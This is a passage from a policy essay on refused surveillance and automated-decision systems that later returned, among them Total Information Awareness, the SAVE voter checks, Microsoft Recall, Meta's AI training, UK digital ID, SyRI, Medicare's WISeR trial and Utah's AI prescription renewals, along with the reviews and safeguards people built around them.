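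### Which explanation fits

The milder returns of face recognition in consumer products fit the learning view, if that view counts better safeguards as learning. Facebook brought the technology back to Europe in 2018 as an opt-in feature. Meta's scam checks in 2024 affected few people, and the company deleted their data. Meta itself made the change in both cases, so these were real returns, and someone could accept them by the same standard they had used before.

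NameTag was at least as intrusive as the feature Meta had closed in 2021 and had a weaker claim to consent. A moving reference point should help a company most in a case like this, but objection did not fade. It was broader in 2026 than the memo's writers had hoped, and Meta removed the code within a day of WIRED's report. The critics had not given up, and exposure had raised *p*, the chance that objecting would work.

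A shifted baseline may still help explain why camera glasses sell in the millions after the backlash against Google Glass. If better products were the only reason, buyers' opinions should have changed more than those of the people around them, who don't benefit from the glasses. Nobody appears to have measured both groups' opinions over the period, and sales figures can't test this because they cover only buyers.

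In American policing, crime and new conditions explain the open reversals better than forgetting does. The borrowed searches in San Francisco and the live alerts in New Orleans fit none of these three explanations, because the public was never asked and mostly didn't know. They are more like what happened with Singapore's contact-tracing data, where an organisation used access it already had.

Britain's return to face recognition after 2020 is the clearest example of institutions learning. A court identified the faults, the police wrote new rules, and another court accepted the London force's version. This explains why the police resumed using the technology, but not why they use it on such a scale. Fading public objection doesn't explain the scale either, because about four in five people were already comfortable with watchlist searches in 2020 and the figure has hardly changed. The original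 objectors, including Big Brother Watch and Liberty, are still opposed.

In Britain, Parliament's baseline has moved. In 2017 it could have decided whether police should scan crowds at all. When it considers the promised Police Reform Bill, it will be deciding how to regulate vans that forces already own and operations that have already led to arrests, so a refusal would mean taking away a capability police already use. This can influence members of Parliament even if they remember how things stood in 2017. The EU, by contrast, wrote its list of permitted purposes before most of its police forces had face recognition systems, and any government there that wants to go beyond the list will have to ask for the change openly.

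## Data collection: central databases, personal records and AI training data

An organisation that already holds personal records can put them to a new use by changing a rule or a default setting, or by linking two databases, whereas police need cameras and software before they can scan a street. This has happened, or nearly happened, with American government records, Microsoft's Recall software, Meta's AI training in Europe and British identity cards.

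### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a national data center for the United States. Twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often couldn't find out what data existed. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the center would have gathered the tapes, made them compatible and given researchers results that didn't identify anyone.

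At congressional hearings in the summer of 1966, the proposal's supporters couldn't explain how the center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Time wrote that critics saw it as a "computerized fact vampire", and the New York Times wrote of an Orwellian nightmare. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that nobody intended to build dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by".

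In 1967 the Bureau of the Budget, which was planning the center, retreated and said the center would hold only samples and summaries, so it would never have a record of everyone. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the project until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the bureau's successor had stopped working on it. Congress never voted on the plan, and the center was never built.

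Part of the data center proposal survived because the Census Bureau was already using existing government records. The bureau had used tax returns in its business statistics since 1954, and in 1982 it saved close to $70 million by using existing records instead of sending four million questionnaires to small businesses. Kraus traces the Privacy Act of 1974 partly to the data center debate. The act restricts what agencies may disclose about a person without consent and requires them to give public notice when they change how they use records.

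### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the retired admiral John Poindexter urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a system he called Total Information Awareness, which would search public and private records for signs of terrorist plans. The system caused another outcry, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding. "The lights are out," said Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

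The law, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred spending on the programme, its components and any successor. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which a classified annex described. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

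Parts of the programme then moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) reports that the architecture linking the tools was renamed "Basketball" and the software for anticipating attacks "Topsail". According to *TIA Lives On*, a consulting firm had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build the architecture. Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press that Congress also left intact a similar $64 million programme at the same office.

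The research office kept the experiments but dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections, according to Military.com's *"TIA," NSA* (2006). It also abandoned work on audit trails, which record who has searched for what. By 2006 the NSA was one of the biggest patrons of Poindexter's idea, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006).

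The capability therefore came back with a narrower legal scope and weaker safeguards. Nobody in Congress had to change position, because the same section of the act contained both the refusal and the exception. Protest did die down after 2003, but the public wasn't allowed to read the annex and so had little chance to object to it.

### Joining federal records since 2025

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "information silos", the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025). Its stated purpose is to remove barriers to data sharing so that the government can detect overpayments and fraud. Agency heads must give federal officials access to unclassified records and let agencies consolidate them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. POGO, a government watchdog group,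 argues that the order breaks with good data security and helps deportation at the expense of privacy. Congress did not vote on the order, but that December a House member introduced a bill, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), that would write it into law.

The largest known change is to SAVE, a system that Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. For nearly four decades, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an official generally checked one person at a time, using a number from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the system ordinarily couldn't confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

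In 2025, under a separate order on elections, DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states use it to check whole voter lists. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match its files, whether each person is a citizen and whether each person has died. If the state supplied only part of a number and the agency finds a match, it gives DHS the full number to keep.

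States have run tens of millions of voters through the new version of SAVE. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that it has wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens as possible noncitizens. Social Security files can be out of date for people who have become citizens. Anyone SAVE can't confirm as a citizen may have to prove their citizenship to stay on the voter roll.

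In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the modified SAVE system, writing that Congress had expressly prohibited the government from centralising Americans' personal information (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September by a 6–3 vote (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). The majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) relied on a 1996 immigration law that lets agencies share citizenship information with DHS despite any other law. It thought this provision probably overrides the Privacy Act. The modified system can therefore run while the appeal continues, but its legality is still undecided.

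Courts have been less permissive about tax records. After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, asked the IRS for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that wasn't a real postcode. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it.

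Other cases concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in January 2025. A judge ruled in October 2026 that the federal personnel office had unlawfully given DOGE access to employees' data, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). In a separate case over Social Security data, Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that a Maryland judge has allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE defied earlier orders to stay out of that data.

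| Records | Latest ruling | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security files, through SAVE | Supreme Court, 25 September 2026 | In use during the appeal |
| Tax addresses, for ICE | Appeals court, 8 September 2026 | Sharing blocked |
| Federal employees' files, for DOGE | District court, October 2026 | Access ruled unlawful; plaintiffs want any copies deleted |
| Social Security files, for DOGE | Supreme Court, June 2025 | Access allowed; inquiry into earlier conduct continues |

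These connections go further than the 1965 plan for a data center, which would have produced statistics. SAVE gives an official an answer about a named person, and that person may then have to act on it. The government also expanded SAVE without the public notice that the Privacy Act requires, so better safeguards can't explain the idea's return either.

This is the only case old enough for generational amnesia to matter. Someone who was 30 during Gallagher's hearings would be 90 today. But no survey included the same question in both periods, and the organisations now suing still remember the 1974 act and use it in their case. The Supreme Court's reasoning suggests that a later exception can also weaken an old refusal. Congress passed an exception for immigration in 1996, and almost thirty years later the government used it to check the citizenship of American voters.

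### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. The software takes a screenshot every few seconds if the screen has changed, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen. The screenshots stay on the computer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept the extracted text in a database that other programs, including malware, could read if they ran under the user's account.

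On 7 June Microsoft promised changes, and on 13 June it pulled Recall from the launch planned for the following week. It began testing a rebuilt version with volunteers that November and made it generally available on 25 April 2025.

| | Version announced in May 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Opening the archive | No further check after signing in | Face, fingerprint or PIN |
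| Stored images and text | Readable by other programs once the user has signed in | Encrypted, with the keys held in a security chip |
| Passwords and card numbers | No filter | Filter on by default |
| Removal | Users could turn it off | Users can also uninstall it |
| What it records | Almost everything on the screen, every few seconds | The same, apart from what the filter catches |
| Where it keeps the record | On the computer | On the computer |

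Nearly all the changes concern who can access the archive and whether the user chooses to have one. They gave people who feared that a thief would read the archive good reason to accept the second version, but gave much less reason to people who thought a computer shouldn't keep one at all, though they could now leave it off. The filter is also imperfect. When the technology site Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, Recall saved a card number typed into a plain text file.

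The opt-in doesn't protect the people a Recall user talks to, because Recall can save messages that a friend had set to disappear. For this reason, Signal, the encrypted messaging app, began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default in May 2025. The web browser Brave blocked Recall that July. Both measures were technical and didn't depend on persuading Microsoft.

Microsoft itself withdrew Recall, fixed the specific faults that critics had found, and brought it back, so the learning view fits better here than in any of the other cases. Whether the outcome looks like an improvement still depends on the baseline. The 2025 version is much safer than the 2024 one, but an ordinary PC in 2023 kept no such archive. Nobody seems to have surveyed users before and after the changes, so the quieter reception could mean that users approved of them or that most users didn't own a PC that could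 run Recall.

### Meta's training on European posts

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU.

The main dispute was over opt-in and opt-out rules. An opt-in rule lets a company use data only from people who agree, while an opt-out rule lets it use data from everyone who doesn't refuse. Suppose that out of a hundred users, ten would agree, ten would refuse and eighty would ignore the message. The company would get ten people's posts under an opt-in rule and ninety people's under an opt-out rule, even though the users' opinions are the same.

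European law allows both opt-in and opt-out arrangements in some circumstances. A company can ask for consent, or it can rely on its "legitimate interests" if users' rights don't outweigh them, though it must then let people object. Meta chose legitimate interests in 2024. That December, the European Data Protection Board said that such interests could in principle justify training AI, depending on the case. Meta relied on them again in 2025.

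Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on its users' data, and began on 27 May. It uses adults' public posts and comments and what people type to its AI assistant, but not private messages between friends. The Irish regulator said Meta had improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use, given people longer to respond and added measures to remove identifying details from the data.

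On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency injunction against Meta's AI training. After a preliminary examination, the judges found that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users, who could object or make their posts private. They also rejected the argument that Meta was unlawfully combining data from its different services. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein turned down a Dutch foundation's similar application for lack of urgency, so it didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

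Meta's plans had barely changed. The regulators had changed their position, partly because they had settled on a reading of the law and partly because Meta had improved the notices and the form. The 2024 announcement may also have helped. Under European law, the balance between people's rights and a company's interests depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, and by 2025 users had had a year's warning. This is circular, since announcing a practice can help justify it, and American courts face the same problem when they ask whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

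There is little sign that users were persuaded. In a 2025 survey of German users commissioned by noyb, which opposes the plan, only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. The figure can't show a trend because no comparable survey exists from 2024. But if it is roughly right, most people whose posts Meta now uses have not agreed in any ordinary sense. They may not have objected because of digital resignation or indifference, or because they didn't read Meta's email. Anyone who objects later can keep their posts out of future training, but can't easily remove them from a model already trained on them.

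### British identity cards

Britain scrapped its wartime identity cards in 1952. Tony Blair's Labour government legislated for new ones in the Identity Cards Act 2006, with a central register that would hold fingerprints and a record of when organisations had checked a person's identity. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, promised that the cards would never be compulsory for British citizens. Only about 15,000 people had one when a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition took office in May 2010. The coalition abolished the cards that December and destroyed the register two months later.

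On 26 September 2025, another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital identity that people would keep on their phones. It would include a name, date of birth, photograph and nationality or residency status. Nobody would have to carry it or show it to the police, but by 2029 everyone starting a job would need it to prove their right to work.

A petition against the plan collected nearly three million signatures, and members of Parliament debated it on 8 December. The signatories were self-selected and made up about 4 per cent of the population, so polls are a better guide to general opinion. In June 2025, the research group More in Common found 53 per cent in favour of digital identity and 19 per cent against. Just after the announcement, it found 31 per cent in favour and 45 per cent against.

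In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to have the digital identity. Employers would still have to check workers' status digitally by 2029, but workers could use the digital identity, a passport or an electronic visa.

The 2025 scheme would have held less information than the 2006 register, and the government proposed safeguards against its wider use. But it would have been more coercive than anything in force in 2010, because people would have needed its ID to take a job. Labour proposed both schemes and its opponents fought them, so the parties had mostly kept their positions.

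The polls don't fit a simple account of fading objection. By June 2025 most people liked the general idea, possibly because fifteen years of banking apps and digital tickets had changed what seemed normal. Much of that support disappeared within days once Starmer attached a compulsory condition to it. He was unpopular by then, and some people may have been reacting to him rather than to the scheme. Still, approval of the idea in surveys poorly predicted whether people would accept a real scheme.

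### The size of the step and the size of the objection

| Case | What came back, compared with what was refused | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | Narrower in law, with fewer safeguards | Little, since most of it was secret |
| US federal records | Larger than the 1965 plan | Several lawsuits, with mixed results |
| Microsoft Recall | Similar recording, much better security, off by default | Some app makers blocked it |
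| Meta's AI training | Nearly the same, with better notices | Regulators gave way; campaigners did not |
| UK digital identity | Less data than in 2006, but compulsory for work | Nearly three million signatures; support fell 22 points |

The Recall and digital identity cases roughly fit the idea that people object to large steps and let small ones pass. Microsoft met less resistance after it narrowed its product. Starmer proposed a large change all at once and had to back down. Meta's case doesn't fit, because a regulator objected to its plan in 2024, yet almost the same plan went ahead in 2025.

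The National Data Center fits the simple model of a moving reference point least well. It was a modest step, and became more modest after 1967, yet it caused a national outcry. Gallagher and the newspapers were reacting to what the center might become, which the model leaves out. People who look that far ahead can object to a small step as strongly as to a large one, so dividing a change into smaller steps won't make them accept it.

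Objection also depended on how easily people could see the step and do something about it. Starmer announced digital identity to the whole country, and it would have affected anyone changing jobs. People could oppose it by signing a petition, which takes a minute. The change to SAVE was a new link between two government computer systems, and fighting it took a lawsuit. The League of Women Voters and other groups sued in September 2025, about four months after the new version began operating. By the time Sooknanan ruled the following June, several states had run their entire voter lists through the new version.

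## Automated decisions: from limits on machine-only rulings to wider use

When SAVE fails to confirm that a voter is a citizen, an election official still has to decide what to do. European data protection law puts a lot of weight on this kind of human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count, but recommending a film would not. France had a similar rule in 1978 and the EU adopted one in 1995, so lawmakers restricted machine-only decisions long before most organisations could make them.

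### When a human signs but doesn't decide

An organisation could try to get round a limit on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* deals with this by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, adds that the review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

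Even a review by a highly qualified person can be a token one. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the figure is right, the doctors were signing refusals that software had decided, because nobody can assess a claim in that time.

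The human may also work for a different organisation from the one that runs the automated system. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, while the bank attributed the decision to a member of staff.

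### Britain loosens the rule and EU governments hesitate

Article 22 has always had exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

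| | GDPR Article 22 | UK rules since February 2026 | Commission proposal, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A right not to face such decisions | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed only on listed grounds |
| Grounds | Contract, law or explicit consent | Most lawful grounds for using personal data | The same three, but the contract ground applies even if a human could have decided |
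| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Still restricted, with similar exceptions | No change |
| What the person can do | Get a human to intervene, comment, contest the decision | The same, and the organisation must explain that it made such a decision | No change |
| Who settles what counts as human involvement | Courts and regulators | Ministers too, by regulation | Courts and regulators |

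The British change resembles the switch from opt-in to opt-out in Meta's AI training. An employer that wanted software to reject job applicants once had to find an applicable exception. It can now usually go ahead, and an applicant who wants a human involved has to ask. Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament that the clause removed an existing right for all decisions that don't use sensitive data. Ministers can define meaningful human involvement both under these rules and under the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), so a future minister could declare a brief check sufficient without a new act of Parliament.

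Parliament made this change openly, but in one clause of a long data bill, and nobody seems to have surveyed the public about it both before and after. The Act doesn't require organisations to show that their software makes better decisions than people, so learning from experience is a weak explanation for the change. The safeguards for people who contest a decision are much the same as before.

The Commission's proposal keeps all three grounds, and its important change is to the contract ground. At present, a lender may struggle to argue that automation was necessary if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would remove that difficulty. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. National governments then seem to have backed away from the change. In February, their negotiators discussed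 a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. The draft is only a negotiating position, and the old article stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a replacement.

### SyRI and the law its critics call a successor

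In 2014 the Dutch Parliament authorised SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. Public bodies pooled their records on matters such as work, benefits, housing and debts, and software picked out people who seemed likely to be committing fraud. Officials then decided whether to investigate. The software could not stop anyone's benefits, so the government could say that a human always made the decision.

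On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people flagged by the model could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. Officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The judges left open whether Article 22 applied, but they found that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned, even before anyone acted on it. The government did not appeal.

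That April the Dutch government sent Parliament a bill on data-sharing partnerships, which opponents called "Super SyRI". The Senate passed it four years later, and it took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law covers four existing partnerships, which work on organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex cases involving both care and policing. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that it lets public bodies exchange data about citizens with organisations such as banks. Its opponents included the trade union FNV and a council representing benefit claimants, both parties to the case against SyRI.

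Both laws let organisations combine records that people gave to each of them separately, to single out individuals for attention. SyRI used a hidden model to search whole neighbourhoods for fraud, whereas the new law regulates partnerships with narrower tasks. But the new law also lets private companies take part, which SyRI did not.

The safeguards are better too. People receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, with exceptions that the justice minister had to assure senators would not become the norm. Notices partly address the court's objection to secrecy, but people don't necessarily learn from them why a partnership took an interest in them.

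Objections persisted during those four years. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1* reports that the bill went back to the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, for further opinions. The government amended it, and the Council of State concluded that the changes largely met its requirements. Dutch institutions learned, as British ones did after the ruling on face recognition, but in both countries legislators were writing rules for work that agencies were already doing.

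### The exam grades that did not come back

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too generous, so for most classes its statistical model ignored them and used the rankings. It gave each school a spread of grades based on the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the current students' previous attainment, and assigned those grades in rank order. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently got a top grade could therefore miss out on one. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools.

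Schools gave out A-level results on 13 August, and about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had estimated. Ofqual maintained that it had not made automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Teachers had supplied input to the grading model but had no say over its output. On 17 August, after street protests and threats of legal action, the government gave every student the teachers' estimate unless the model's grade was higher.

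No part of this method appears to have returned. Teachers set the grades when the government cancelled exams again in 2021, and students have sat exams since 2022. Exam boards use statistics about each year's students to choose grade boundaries, as they did before 2020, but a student's grade depends on their own marks. Ofqual said in 2024 that AI could not be the sole marker of a student's work.

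The simplest reason the refusal held is that nobody needed the model once exams resumed. No company was selling it, and no agency had reorganised its work around it. The students were also well placed to object, because they all got their results on one morning, their schools could tell them what their teachers had estimated, and they stood to lose university places within days. In the earlier inequality, *d* was large and *p* was high, and the teacher's estimate gave each student a fixed reference point.

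Students' objections to the model had little to do with its accuracy. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent in 2020, so Ofqual had been right that teachers' estimates were generous. Students preferred a generous teacher to a statistical model that marked them down for their school's history, and better software would not have changed that preference.

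### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Neither of the American cases began with a refusal in the strict sense. Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, had paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026, a trial called WISeR began requiring doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to seek approval for a set of services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

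Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the main safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay a claim. Medicare reduces that share for low quality scores, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

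The trial started badly. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told Medicare that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve everything until the software was ready. In February, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three days. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous".

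Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six states in the trial with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the trial received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of requiring permission, which would probably reduce treatment even if humans did all the reviewing.

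The trial has drawn opposition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the trial's founding document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that Medicare should have sent it to Congress first. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that an attempt at repeal failed in July on a party-line vote. In June, a Republican-led House committee had voted to cut off the trial's funding, but that bill stalled. Congress will soon have another chance to stop the trial, because the current funding law expires on 11 December.

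A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the trial. A proposal to let contractors review cancer treatment would have looked drastic in 2025, when Medicare seldom required approval. It may look less drastic to someone who compares it with WISeR.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The AI questions the patient, checks for side effects and drug interactions, and either recommends a renewal or refers the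 case to a doctor. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances or change a treatment.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the doctors' role in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

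The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was running. On 20 April the board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the current stage, but the board was also worried about later stages.

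The early results are encouraging, though they come from Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second usually approved the renewal, so at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the AI's referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more. The state has started an independent review. About three months in, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

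The company told Fierce Healthcare that it would check 10 per cent of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires a check of every case in that stage. Unless one side misspoke or the state has amended the terms, the safeguard became weaker before the stage began.

The wider programme has moved faster. In April officials reassured the board that the AI was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that by October the state had approved another company's AI to start prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. Officials broke no promise, because the prohibition applied only to Doctronic. A first prescription for acne cream is a small step from Doctronic's renewals, though a large one from the law as it stood in 2025. The state took that step before Doctronic's trial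 had finished or produced independent results.

It is hard to tell whether the board has been persuaded. Officials formed a joint working group with the board and, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, asked for its help assessing about 40 new proposals. Members who disagreed with the whole idea might still join the group to influence the details.

### From deciding to reviewing to hearing appeals

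In Utah, the human role is due to shrink from making decisions to checking them, and then to checking only a sample. British law now allows an organisation to move directly from having a human make decisions to having a human hear complaints about them. The other cases fit this pattern less well. England's exam model failed before it could become routine, and Dutch officials still choose whom to investigate. Medicare's WISeR added a review where there had been none, which took authority from the patient's own doctor.

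A low rate of overturned outputs is poor evidence on its own that reviewers should withdraw, though supporters of automation might cite it. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *k* of its mistakes, they will overturn *e* × *k* of its outputs (ignoring any correct ones they overturn). A rate of 3 per cent could mean that the system errs 3 per cent of the time and reviewers catch every mistake, or that it errs 30 per cent of the time and they catch one mistake in ten.

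From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The low rate probably reflected weak review, since researchers found that many clerks lacked the time or feared having to justify themselves to a supervisor.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62 per cent of WISeR requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review. Physicians therefore reversed roughly 58 per cent of the initial refusals (22 of every 38). The data cover a short period in one state, but they suggest that the review was more than a formality and that many patients would have been denied treatment without it.

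People can catch a machine's mistakes if they have other information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-welfare tool show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were more likely to overrule the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had heard the details of each case themselves, but a doctor checking an AI's summary may not have.

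An appeals process can correct only the denials that someone appeals. In 2023, patients or doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of denials by private plans that compete with traditional Medicare, and the plans reversed about 82 per cent of the appealed denials. Out of every 1,000 denials, the plans reversed roughly 96, and no one challenged about 880. The unchallenged denials were probably sounder on average, since people tend to appeal when they have a good case, but nobody knows how much sounder.

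Sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose Utah's AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous. Doctors who check 5 per cent will see, on average, one dangerous renewal every two months, while about 19 others reach patients unchecked. Doctronic's first stage covers 250 patients, which is also too few to rule out a fault that affects one in a thousand. The state could at least measure *k* while doctors are still checking everything, by planting requests with known mistakes among the ones they review.

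## Experiments on whether small steps change what people accept

Utah officials decided how quickly to reduce doctors' role in AI prescriptions, and Meta decided when to bring back face recognition. Neither case can show whether smaller steps made people more accepting, because no comparison group received the same technology all at once. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to a gradual or a sudden change. Psychologists have run such experiments with jars of coins, coloured dots and imaginary bribes, but apparently not with surveillance or AI.

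### Coins in a jar

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes the experiment closest to the claim about small steps. Acting as auditors, 76 people saw pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the sum. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, so they gained from approving inflated ones, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if the approved estimate was more than 10 per cent out. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The others saw the estimates rise by 40 cents a round to the same $14.

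Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43 and 12 per cent. Participants in that study then made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group valued the jars at $11.14 on average and the abrupt group at $10.23, so the small steps seemed to have changed what people believed as well as what they approved.

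Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

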